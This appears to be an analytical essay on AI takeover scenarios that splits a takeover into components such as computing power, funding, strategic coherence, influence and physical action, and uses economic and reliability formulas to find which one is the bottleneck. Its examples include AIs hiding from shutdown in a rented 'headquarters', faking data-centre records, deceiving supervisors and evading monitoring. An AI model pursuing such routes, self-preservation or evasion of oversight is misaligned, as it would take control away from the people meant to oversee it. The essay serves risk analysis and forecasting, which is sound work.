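# Which missing capability limits an AI takeover? Finding the bottleneck in a scenario broken into parts

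## What is a takeover scenario made of, and why ask which part is hardest?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the decisions that matter most to humanity, against human wishes. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of this idea, and experts still disagree about whether it could happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says that some researchers find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

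The AI in such a scenario is misaligned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended objectives. Misalignment can arise without any obvious mistake. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and its behaviour in training did not reveal the difference.

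An agent that runs to the wrong end of a game level harms nobody, but a far more capable system with the wrong goal might. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so such a system has a reason to acquire them. Researchers call this argument instrumental convergence. Those who analyze takeover scenarios mostly take this motive as given and ask what a misaligned AI would have to be able to do to succeed.

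Definitions of takeover differ on borderline cases. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) counts only cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and excludes power they get by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deal. Loss of control, a term common in policy documents, is broader. It covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, even if those systems don't govern anything.

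Researchers can't run a takeover as an experiment, but they can test whether a model can copy itself to a new server or whether it deceives a supervisor in a staged task. This is the main reason for breaking the scenario into parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such results as early evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. Breaking the scenario down also helps people find out what they disagree about. Two people with very different views of the overall risk may differ on a single point, such as whether the AI would need robots.

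A component is one thing an AI must be able to do or obtain for a given takeover scenario to succeed. A route is a set of components that would together be enough, and a scenario may have several routes. The required level of a component is how good the AI must be at it for the route to work against the resistance it would meet. Persuading a landlord to lease a warehouse takes less skill than persuading an army to stand down, and both get harder once people are suspicious. The required levels for real scenarios are mostly unknown. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not agree on what combination of capabilities loss of control would take, or at what level.

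### The five components

Access to computing power comes first in most accounts, since an AI system needs chips to run. More chips let it run more copies of itself, or run them faster. The AI could rent or steal this access, or it could stay on its developer's machines and conceal what it uses them for.

Funding pays for whatever the AI cannot take, such as server time, property, equipment, and work by people who may not know whom they work for. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) sketches a hypothetical agent that pays for extra computing power by reporting software flaws to companies that offer rewards for them.

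Strategic coherence is the ability to pursue one plan over a long time, judge what matters, recover from errors and coordinate many copies of oneself. It differs from skill at any single task. A system might write excellent software but abandon a six-month plan after a week or two, or run a thousand copies of itself that interfere with one another's work.

Influence over people covers persuasion, deception, threats and honest bargains. People sign leases, hold bank accounts, guard data centres and command armies, so an AI that can influence the right people can use what they control. Physical action covers all the physical work a takeover requires, from replacing a failed electrical transformer to building weapons. Robots could do this work, and so could people the AI has hired or deceived. The components therefore overlap, because an AI could use money or influence to get physical work done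 and could use money to buy computing power.

### Where such lists come from

Holden Karnofsky published an influential early version in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. Earlier writers, most notably Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that invents overwhelming technology or manipulates people at will. Karnofsky argued that AI could be dangerous without these abilities. He assumed AIs that could each do roughly what a human can do working remotely from a computer, then estimated how many there might be.

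The count depends on how much more computation it takes to train an AI than to run it. Karnofsky assumed 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for one year, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and around 6% of the world's working-age population. The number would then grow, because profits could pay for more rented hardware and research could reduce the computation each copy needs.

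A reader objected that a developer who had spent its whole budget on training would have no money left to run what it had trained. Karnofsky replied that anyone who could fund a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it had worked, and that falling prices would soon make running it affordable anyway. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on investors' willingness to provide more money as well as on arithmetic.

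Humans could stop even a large number of AIs by switching off their servers. Karnofsky suggested that the AIs could avoid this by setting up a "headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent one in their own names, or the AIs might fake the records of a company's data centre so that its machines appear to be doing ordinary work. From there the AIs could earn money, recruit more allies, and build or take over military equipment.

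He described two kinds of scenario, which show why one scenario can have several routes. Both have the same components, but the AI already has different ones at the start. If humans have already spread AI through the economy, the AIs start with vast computing power and perhaps control of robots and drones, but they still need a safe base and a way to act together. If humans have kept AI scarce, a single system has to break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, win over a few people, earn money and buy more computing power, with each step providing the resources for the next.

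Strategic coherence gets the least attention in the essay. Karnofsky assumed from the start that the AIs would coordinate against humanity, and said only that they would have many ways to do so, such as emailing each other. When a commenter asked why AIs with slightly different goals would cooperate, he replied that the question was outside the essay's scope, but that AIs from very similar training processes had at least a reasonable chance of sharing goals or finding it easy to work together. The essay's argument is therefore about resources, and it gives little help in judging whether hundreds of millions of copies could stick to one plan.

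Later lists fall into two families. Some name resources, as Karnofsky did: the power-seeking agent that Bollinger and colleagues profile accumulates computing power, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. Others name abilities that a tester could look for in a model. Bengio and colleagues tabulate seven of these and note that the selection is not exhaustive:

- agentic capabilities, meaning the capacity to make and carry out plans, use tools and delegate tasks despite obstacles
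- deception, or behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want
- situational awareness, such as knowing that a test is under way
- oversight evasion, which means getting around monitoring or disabling it
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself

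The table does not include money or machinery. Bengio and colleagues treat an AI's surroundings separately, by considering how important the systems it works with are, the channels through which it can act, and the permissions it holds. That suits a laboratory deciding what to test before a release, but a whole takeover scenario also involves funding and physical action, so the five components include these alongside the more mental abilities. Agentic capabilities belong mainly to strategic coherence, while deception, theory of mind and persuasion belong mainly to influence over people. Replication depends partly on finding computing power to run the copies.

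Uuk and colleagues extracted eight properties from published threat models: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. They describe these as necessary contributors to loss of control, which seems too strong for some of the eight. Goal misgeneralisation (the coin example) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored) are two ways a system can become misaligned, and a system that became misaligned in one way hardly needs the other. Uuk and colleagues have better grounds for declining to merge their findings into one estimate, since nobody knows whether the eight together would be sufficient and no validated model specifies how they combine.

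*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem more coarsely, into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. The five components all belong under capability. Motive is the scenario's starting assumption. The need for evasion raises the level each component requires, because human monitoring is part of the resistance that every component has to overcome. Many systems can earn money easily enough, for example, but doing so unnoticed is harder.

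### Three endpoints

What an AI would need also depends on where the scenario ends. People use "takeover" loosely for at least three outcomes: AIs control human institutions, AIs can survive without human help, or AIs kill everyone. Only the first and last fit the definition above, because an AI population could in principle maintain itself while humans still made all the important decisions.

AIs could control institutions while still depending on people, just as human rulers have usually depended on others to grow their food. Ajeya Cotra, writing in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and robustly hold it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Surviving without any humans is a different requirement, because AIs and their machines would have to maintain the power supply, the chip factories and everything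 those depend on.

Killing everyone is harder than causing a catastrophe. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied how an AI might do it, and he reported the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They concluded that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team did not rule extinction out, but found that an AI would need all four of the following to cause it: the objective itself, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

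Cotra also holds that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, but her reason is that they would otherwise destroy themselves too. That reason applies only to AIs whose goals require them to survive. Vermeer's applies even to an AI indifferent to its own survival, because someone or something would still have to kill the remaining people after society collapses. Greenblatt guesses that about 25% of takeovers would lead to extinction, so on his view most would leave some humans alive but out of power.

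The components change character from one endpoint to the next:

| Component | Controlling human institutions | Surviving without human help | Killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Enough for the copies that do the work; humans can service the machines | Chips and electricity from a supply chain with no human workers | Machines that keep running while society collapses |
| Funding | Pays for servers, property and helpers | Helps during construction; worthless with nobody left to pay | Helps with preparation only |
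| Strategic coherence | A long plan against opponents who react | Repairs, supplies and new technology, indefinitely | Secrecy beforehand and follow-through afterwards |
| Influence over people | Officials and workers who go on cooperating | Useful only while people are still building the machinery | People who help, and others who fail to notice |
| Physical action | Human hands can do much of it | Machines must do all of it | Control of the means of killing, and reach into isolated communities |

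### Why the hardest part matters

The bottleneck is, roughly, the component whose improvement would do most to make the scenario possible or bring it closer. Forecasts depend on beliefs about the bottleneck, though these often go unstated. A forecaster who thinks takeover requires robots that can run mines and chip factories will base their estimated date on progress in robotics. Another, who thinks hired or deceived people could do the physical work, may consider those robots irrelevant and give a much earlier date.

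The choice of tests also depends on which part is hardest, because evaluators have limited time and access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the independent evaluator METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that those agents plausibly had both the means and a motive to set up a minimal rogue deployment, in which AI agents operate without human knowledge or permission. How alarming that is depends on how hard it would be for a few hidden agents to go on to control a government. If the later steps are easy, the finding describes most of the danger, but if they are hard, the next tests should measure that difficulty.

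The same beliefs affect where people look for danger outside the laboratory. Cotra suggests asking how misaligned AIs would eventually become self-sufficient, and then watching for steps toward it. Someone who expects an AI to rule through human institutions would instead look at who is taking instructions from AI systems and whether those people could still refuse.

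## What makes one component the binding bottleneck?

The "bottleneck" to an AI takeover can mean the component that is furthest from its required level today, the one that will be ready last, or the one whose improvement would most raise the chance that the whole scenario succeeds. These may be different components, and people can easily switch between these meanings within a single argument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strategic coherence has a gap of 16 that halves every four months, while robotics has a gap of 4 that halves every year. If a component is ready when its gap reaches 1, coherence needs four halvings and is ready in 16 months, while robotics needs only two but takes 24 months. Robotics would then be ready last despite having the smaller gap. But if hired people could do the physical work, better robots might add little to the AI's chances, however late they arrived.

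A gap describes only the present, so finding the binding bottleneck requires asking what would happen if one component improved and everything else stayed the same. Economists, project planners and reliability engineers worked on versions of this problem decades ago, and their tools apply fairly well here.

### The largest gap

In some systems, the largest gap alone determines the outcome. Economists had traditionally treated the supply of a public good, which benefits a whole community whoever provides it, as the sum of what each member contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes other ways contributions can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution. A sea wall that neighbours build in sections works this way, because water comes in over the lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the largest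 contribution, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and everyone uses the best one.

To apply the weakest-link rule to a takeover, let xᵢ be the AI's current level at component i as a share of the required level. This is the gap turned upside down, so a gap of 10 gives xᵢ = 0.1. The AI's overall readiness, Y, is then

Y = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

and the scenario becomes possible when Y reaches 1. Under this rule the weakest link is also the binding bottleneck, unless two components tie for last place. Doubling anything else changes nothing, and improving the weakest link helps only until it draws level with the next weakest.

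The rule fits badly where an AI has several ways to meet the same need. If one way of getting computing power works, for example, it hardly matters that another is worse, so the best-shot rule fits better. Gaps are also hard to compare. An AI that needs twice the money it has can be given a gap of 2, but nobody has a scale on which one AI is twice as persuasive as another. A claim that persuasion has a smaller gap than robotics therefore rests mostly on judgement, even when it comes with numbers.

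### The last to be ready

A component with a small gap can still hold everything up if it improves slowly or has to wait for something else. In the late 1950s the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand looked for a better way to schedule large construction projects, and Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described the method they arrived at. The planner lists every job, gives each one a duration, and records which jobs must finish before others can start. A point where some jobs have finished and others may begin is an event. If tᵢ is the earliest time at which event i can happen, and yᵢⱼ is the duration of the job that leads from event i to event j, then

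tⱼ = max(tᵢ + yᵢⱼ), taken over all the jobs that lead to event j

so each stage has to wait for whichever of the jobs before it finishes last. The same calculation, run backwards from the finishing date, gives the latest time at which each job can end without delaying the project. A job is critical if the time available for it is exactly as long as the job takes. Any other job has some spare time, which planners call float. The critical jobs form at least one unbroken path from start to finish, and the length of that path is the length of the project.

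In an invented takeover example, an AI wants its own server site. It needs six months to earn the money, then two to lease a building and three to install the machines, or 11 months in all. Meanwhile, it needs seven months to recruit the installation crew. Recruitment is the longest single job, but the crew is ready a month before the building is, so faster recruitment would gain the AI nothing. If it earned the money a month sooner, it would finish in 10 months. The two paths would then be equally long, and to finish any sooner the AI would have to speed up both, or speed up the installation, which lies on both.

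DuPont's first full test was the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of six engineers divided into 393 jobs. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and the company's ordinary schedulers had left three of those seven off their own list of critical deliveries. Because so few jobs controlled the finishing date, the team found it could save two months by adding 1% to the variable direct cost. Kelley and Walker thought that a manager who had to save time without this analysis would probably have sped up everything, at many times the price.

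Those schedulers were experienced and working on a familiar kind of project, yet they missed nearly half of the critical deliveries. Anyone who picks the critical component of an AI takeover by intuition is in a much worse position, because nobody has ever seen one happen.

Kelley and Walker made less progress when the durations were uncertain, as they are in research. They could estimate the spread of likely finishing times but could not find a satisfactory measure of how critical each job was. This problem is severe in forecasts of AI capabilities. A forecaster might believe that robotics would arrive last in most plausible futures and coherence in the rest, in which case no single component is the critical one.

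The method also assumes that every job on the diagram has to be done, but a takeover scenario may have several routes. The slowest component might belong only to a route that the AI never needs.

### The improvement that makes the most difference

Reliability engineers often have to decide which part of a machine to improve first. In 1969 the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a way to measure this, which Rausand explains in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides. Let pᵢ be the probability that component i works, and let h be the probability that the whole system works. The Birnbaum importance of component i is the rate at which h changes as pᵢ changes, with the other probabilities held fixed:

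I(i) = ∂h/∂pᵢ = h(if i certainly works) − h(if i certainly fails)

The two expressions are equal because h rises linearly with pᵢ. Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the rest of the system leaves component i to decide the outcome, as one voter decides an election when everyone else is evenly split. For a takeover, the system is the AI's plan, and it works if the AI succeeds.

Which component is the bottleneck depends on how the components are arranged as well as how reliable each one is. Two components are in series if the system needs both. Then h = p₁p₂, the importance of component 1 is p₂, and the less reliable component has the higher importance. Two components are in parallel if either one is enough. Then h = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, the importance of component 1 is 1 − p₂, and the more reliable component has the higher importance. Fixing the weakest component first is therefore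 right for components in series but can be wrong for components in parallel.

Birnbaum importance does not depend on the component's own probability, so a component can score highly when it already works 99% of the time and has almost no room to improve. A related measure, improvement potential, corrects for this. It is the system's chance of success with a perfect version of component i, minus its chance now:

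improvement potential of i = h(if i certainly works) − h = I(i) × (1 − pᵢ)

This comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask which obstacle matters most. Since perfect components rarely exist, Rausand also gives a version that replaces the component with the best one engineers could realistically build. That version is probably more useful for forecasting, because a forecast for the next year depends on how much each component can improve in that time.

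All of these calculations require a diagram of what depends on what. Safety engineers often use a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how nuclear engineers used such trees to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that would bring about the event. If the event is a takeover, a minimal cut set is a route to it with no unnecessary parts.

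The gates are often the hardest part to fill in. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees for AI catastrophe and labelled some gates "AND/OR?" because it was unclear which combination of measures would make an advanced AI's goals safe. Doubt about a gate is a bigger problem than a rough probability. Attention should go to the weakest component under an AND gate, but the strongest may matter more under an OR gate. Ten years later, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk.

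### How far strength can make up for weakness

The minimum is only one way to combine the components of a chain. Another is to multiply them. Michael Kremer built an economic theory on this idea and named it after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind malfunctioned in the launch-day temperature. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, defined a worker's skill at a task, q, as the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive the worker's performance of it. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. With n tasks and independent mistakes, expected output is

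E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is the amount of capital, α governs how much capital adds, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. Capital and scale can be left aside here. What matters is the product in brackets, in which small failures compound. Ten tasks at 0.95 each leave about 60% of the value.

Kremer assumed that quantity cannot replace quality within a task, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. This assumption bears on Holden Karnofsky's argument from the number of AI copies a developer could run. If success depends on the quality of one long plan, hundreds of millions of mediocre planners may be no better than one. The copies would help if each proposed a plan and the AI could reliably recognise the best, because planning would then be a best-shot problem, but recognising the best plan is itself part of strategic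 coherence.

Multiplying the components also makes each one more valuable as the others improve. Kremer used this to explain why firms with skilled workers in most jobs will pay the most for a skilled worker in the last one. By the same logic, better robots help an AI that can stick to a plan far more than one that can't.

Economists have a more general formula that includes both the minimum and, in effect, the product:

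Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights aᵢ add up to 1 and reflect how much each component counts. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one component can stand in for another. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is high when substitution is easy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) applies a two-input version to capital and labour, where the elasticity today is at most one and the scarcer input holds back output.

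This formula is called the power mean, and *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (Jones, 2008) goes through its special cases. It is the ordinary average when ρ = 1, approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when ρ = −1. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. As ρ grows towards infinity, it approaches the maximum, which is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule.

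The geometric mean of n equally weighted components is the nth root of their product, so it ranks improvements in the same order as Kremer's product. Skills multiply in Kremer's theory, so improving any one of them raises the product, whereas a minimum rises only when the lowest one improves. Jones describes the theory as the extreme case in which only the least productive task matters. That is fair for the quantity of workers, since extra chefs cannot replace a missing waiter, but not for their skills.

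To see the role of ρ, suppose that an AI has 90% of the computing power it needs, 60% of the funding, 20% of the strategic coherence and 10% of the robotics, and that all four have equal weight.

| Rule | ρ | Elasticity | Readiness now | With full robotics | With full coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | infinite | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
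| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | minus infinity | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Under the ordinary average, the AI's good access to computing power makes up for its poor robotics, and improving robotics helps about as much as improving coherence. As ρ falls, the weakest component counts for more, and under the minimum it alone determines the score. If the AI had no robots, its score would still be about 0.43 under the average, but it would be zero under each of the other three rules. In general, the AI can score above zero without a component only when ρ is positive.

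The effect of a small improvement follows the same pattern. Raising component i by 1% raises Y by roughly sᵢ%, where

sᵢ = aᵢxᵢ^ρ / (a₁x₁^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)

With ρ = −1, a 1% improvement in robotics raises readiness by 0.56%, while the same improvement in coherence raises it by 0.28%. With ρ = 1, access, the strongest component, has the largest effect, at 0.5%. With ρ = 0, all four components have the same effect, 0.25%, although their levels are very different. So even someone who knows every gap precisely needs some idea of ρ to tell which component is the binding bottleneck.

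Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied these averages to published scores for AI models on ten cognitive abilities. GPT-5 scored 58% on the ordinary average, 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. The last two were so much lower mainly because the model had scored zero on storing long-term memories. The geometric mean would also have been zero if Fourati had not replaced zeros with a very small positive number. When he raised the memory score to 30% for a hypothetical successor and left the other scores unchanged, the stricter averages rose substantially.

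Fourati handled uncertainty about ρ by averaging the results for all values from −1 to 1, which gave GPT-5 24%. He avoided the pure minimum because it registers no progress until the weakest ability improves. His measure concerns how general an AI's intelligence is, and an AI could be dangerous without being well rounded, so the scores are weak evidence about takeover. His method of using many values of ρ is still useful, because someone who does not know ρ can check whether the same component ranks first for every plausible value. In the table, robotics does so when the test is to bring one component up to its full required level.

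No one has measured ρ for a takeover, and probably no single value would be right, because some components are easier to replace than others. An AI could hire people to do many of the jobs robots would do, but it could not buy the ability to remember its plan. It makes more sense to group the components that can replace one another, estimate the probability that the AI has at least one component in each group, and multiply those probabilities.

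### One route, then two

The next example does this with probabilities, again all invented. An AI has a 0.9 chance of getting access to enough computing power. If it gets that, it has a 0.6 chance of finding the money it needs. If it has both, it has a 0.2 chance of enough strategic coherence, and if it has all three, a 0.1 chance of robots that can do the physical work. Its chance of success is

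0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0108

or about 1%. If the robots were certain, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108. If coherence were certain instead, it would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054. Robots have the larger improvement potential, so robots bind.

Now suppose the AI could also recruit people to do the physical work, with a 0.3 chance of success that is independent of whether it gets robots. The probability that both methods fail is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance that at least one works is 0.37, and the total becomes 0.108 × 0.37 = 0.040.

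| Change | Robots only | Robots or recruited people |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Access certain | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Funding certain | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| Coherence certain | 0.054 | 0.200 |
| Robots certain | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Recruited people certain | not available | 0.108 |

Coherence is now the binding bottleneck, although neither the AI's coherence nor its robots have changed. The AI has only gained a second way to get physical work done, which is to recruit people. This doesn't have to be a good option. Coherence becomes the bottleneck once the chance that robots or recruited people get the work done exceeds 0.2, and that happens when recruited people alone have a chance of about 0.11.

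Treating robots and recruits as independent is convenient, but a police investigation that froze the AI's bank accounts could end both. The assumption doesn't matter much here, because with chances of 0.1 and 0.3, the chance of having at least one must lie between 0.3 and 0.4, however they are related. Making coherence certain would therefore give a total between 0.162 and 0.216, still well above 0.108.

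Links between coherence and the other components are more troublesome. An AI that was better at planning would probably also be better at managing the people it had hired. If making coherence certain also raised the chance of successful recruitment from 0.3 to 0.5, the total would be 0.297 instead of 0.200. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. They also point out that the number of pairwise relationships grows quickly, from ten among five quantities to 45 among ten. There is a separate dispute about whether long chains of such probabilities give sensible totals.

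The bottleneck also depends on the size of the improvement being considered. With robots as the only option, doubling the chance of robots to 0.2 has the same effect as doubling the chance of coherence to 0.4, because each doubles the product. Improving robots raises the total more only when the comparison is between making one component or the other certain, or between adding the same amount to either probability. If a year of progress could realistically raise robots from 0.1 to 0.12 and coherence from 0.2 to 0.4, better robots would raise the total to 0.013 and better coherence would raise it to 0.022. Coherence would then be the bottleneck for that year, even without any recruited people.

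When recruitment is possible, the result depends less on the choice of test. Doubling coherence gives 0.080, doubling recruitment gives 0.069 and doubling robots gives 0.048, so coherence leads on this test as well as on the test of certainty. A bottleneck claim deserves more confidence when it holds under several measures of improvement.

The choice of endpoint can also change which component is the bottleneck. If the AI has to survive without human help, recruited people no longer count. Even with every other number unchanged, the total would fall back to 0.0108 and robots would again be the bottleneck. Two people who disagree about whether robots are the bottleneck may therefore have the same beliefs about robots but different endpoints in mind.

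A component is therefore a bottleneck only for a scenario with a stated endpoint and stated routes to it. "Robots are the bottleneck" is incomplete without these, much as whether a bridge is the slowest part of a journey depends on where the traveller is going and whether there is a ferry.

People trying to prevent a takeover need a slightly different calculation, because they want a component to fail. When robots are the AI's only option, blocking any one of the four components reduces its chance of success to zero. Rausand makes the same point about components in series, which all rank equally on a measure of how much harm their failure does. Blocking the bottleneck is then no more effective than blocking any other component, so the best target is whichever is easiest to block. If the AI can also recruit people, blocking robots completely lowers its chance only from 0.040 to 0.032, while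 blocking recruitment lowers it to 0.011. Blocking access, funding or coherence still reduces it to zero.

Human society also has weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the economic benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because damage to one link in a chain can do great harm. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Weak links lower the skill an attack requires, since an attacker can look for the least protected point. They help less with takeover, which requires the AI to keep control of what it attacks as well as break it.

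### When several components bind, and when none does

Sometimes no single improvement does much good, but a combination does. Jones's earlier work on economic development gives the example of a sock factory, which needs thread, knitting machines, electricity, trained workers, export licences and protection from theft. An instruction manual for making socks is of little use if import restrictions keep out the machines. Jones concludes that economic development usually has no single solution, although fixing the last remaining bottleneck can have a very large effect.

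Under the weakest-link rule, this happens whenever two components tie for lowest. If an AI had 10% of the coherence and 10% of the robotics it needed, with access still at 90% and funding at 60%, raising either coherence or robotics alone to 100% would leave its readiness at 10%. Raising both to 100% would bring readiness to 60%, where funding would become the limit. Such ties should become more common as a scenario gets closer, if scenarios behave like project schedules. Kelley and Walker found that each time planners shorten a project by speeding up its critical jobs, more of the remaining jobs become critical.

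The AI's chance changes less abruptly when the probabilities are multiplied. In the example with robots only, making coherence certain adds 0.043 to the AI's chance and making robots certain adds 0.097, which sum to 0.140. Making both certain adds 0.529, bringing the total to 0.54. Most of that gain comes from having the two together, so crediting it to either one would be artificial. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find a similar effect for firms whose tasks multiply in this way. Automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm may do best to automate several at once even though the machines have been improving gradually. An AI's chances could likewise stay very low through years of progress on single components and then rise quickly.

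Some scenarios have no binding bottleneck. If two necessary components are both impossible, perfecting only one leaves the chance of success at zero, so the obstacle is the pair together. If every component has already reached its required level, something other than missing capability is preventing a takeover, such as the AI not wanting to attempt one.

Having many substitutes within a group can have the same effect. Suppose an AI could get physical work done in five independent ways, each with a 0.5 chance of being available to it. The chance that at least one is available would be 0.97, so making any one of them certain would add only 0.03. Blocking one would lower the chance only to 0.94.

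This makes the answer depend on how finely the analyst divides the components. In the example with recruited people, coherence is the binding component, with a chance of 0.2. Suppose it is split into the four abilities that make it up, all of which the AI needs. If each has a chance of 0.67, their combined chance is still 0.2. But making any one of them certain raises the AI's chance of success only from 0.040 to 0.060, while making robots certain still raises it to 0.108. Physical action now ranks first again, although only the way coherence is divided has changed. Jackson and colleagues list the right level of detail as an open question in AI risk modelling. Until it is answered, it helps to check how many entries each component has, because a list with one entry for robots and six for strategy will tend to make robots look decisive.

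## How is a bottleneck claim argued and tested?

The worked examples used invented probabilities because nobody has measured the real ones. People who say that one component is the bottleneck argue instead from thought experiments, test scores, cost estimates and history. Each kind of argument can usually establish only a weaker claim than the one it is meant to support.

### Supplying a component for free

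One way to test a bottleneck claim is to suppose that the AI already has as much of one capability as it could need, and ask what would still stop it. Jake Steckler, who has commanded a company in the US military, does this in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). He assumes that a swarm of AI agents has total control of the internet and the power grid, and argues that they could still disable almost none of his company's equipment.

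If he is right, controlling networks is not enough to disarm an army. Controlling them could still be necessary, and on some routes the AI never has to disable anything, for instance because commanders agree to stand down.

To find the bottleneck this way, an analyst has to repeat the exercise for every component and compare the results. In the earlier example, where robots are the AI's only way to do physical work, an AI with guaranteed coherence would still fail about 95% of the time, and one with guaranteed robots about 89% of the time. An analyst who tested only one of these components could truthfully report that guaranteeing it is not enough, whichever one they chose.

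The answer also depends on which other abilities are assumed to improve along with the one granted. Better planning would also help an AI recruit people, so an analyst who grants coherence but holds other abilities fixed will understate its importance. Granting "superintelligence" assumes too much, because it includes by definition every mental ability a takeover requires. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) suggests asking instead about "crucial capabilities", which are particular abilities, such as hacking or social manipulation, that could make an AI dangerous even if it was poor at much else.

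Another weakness of thought experiments is that failing to think of a way past an obstacle is only weak evidence that there is none. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by giving people an AI model and testing what they still cannot do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports two such results from biology in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people did laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of steps.

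So the models helped with the written instructions, but something else, perhaps hands-on skill, still held people back. A trial of that size could miss a moderate effect. The models are also more than a year old now, so the trial is better evidence about the obstacle in 2025 than about the obstacle today.

CSIS explains such results with a metaphor of gates and ladders. A gate is the threshold at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. A higher gate is harder to reach, but the outcome is not necessarily more harmful. The actor's ladder is what it already has, such as money, expertise, materials, staff and authority. AI can add rungs, but the rungs still missing matter as much as the ones it adds. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so it brings a state with a nuclear industry much closer to a weapon than it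 brings a novice.

The actor can also be the AI itself, which may start with few resources or many, as in Karnofsky's two kinds of scenario. "AI lacks the money for a takeover" might be true of a copy that has escaped onto a rented server but false of an equally capable copy that runs a company's computer systems with the managers' approval.

The ladder analogy is less helpful for understanding how the rungs combine. A ladder is still usable with a few rungs missing, but advice about uranium enrichment can't replace centrifuges. The analyst therefore still has to work out which missing rungs are indispensable.

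### Comparing ability with a required level

AI developers mostly argue from test scores. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so, which it calls critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds. A model that reaches one might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

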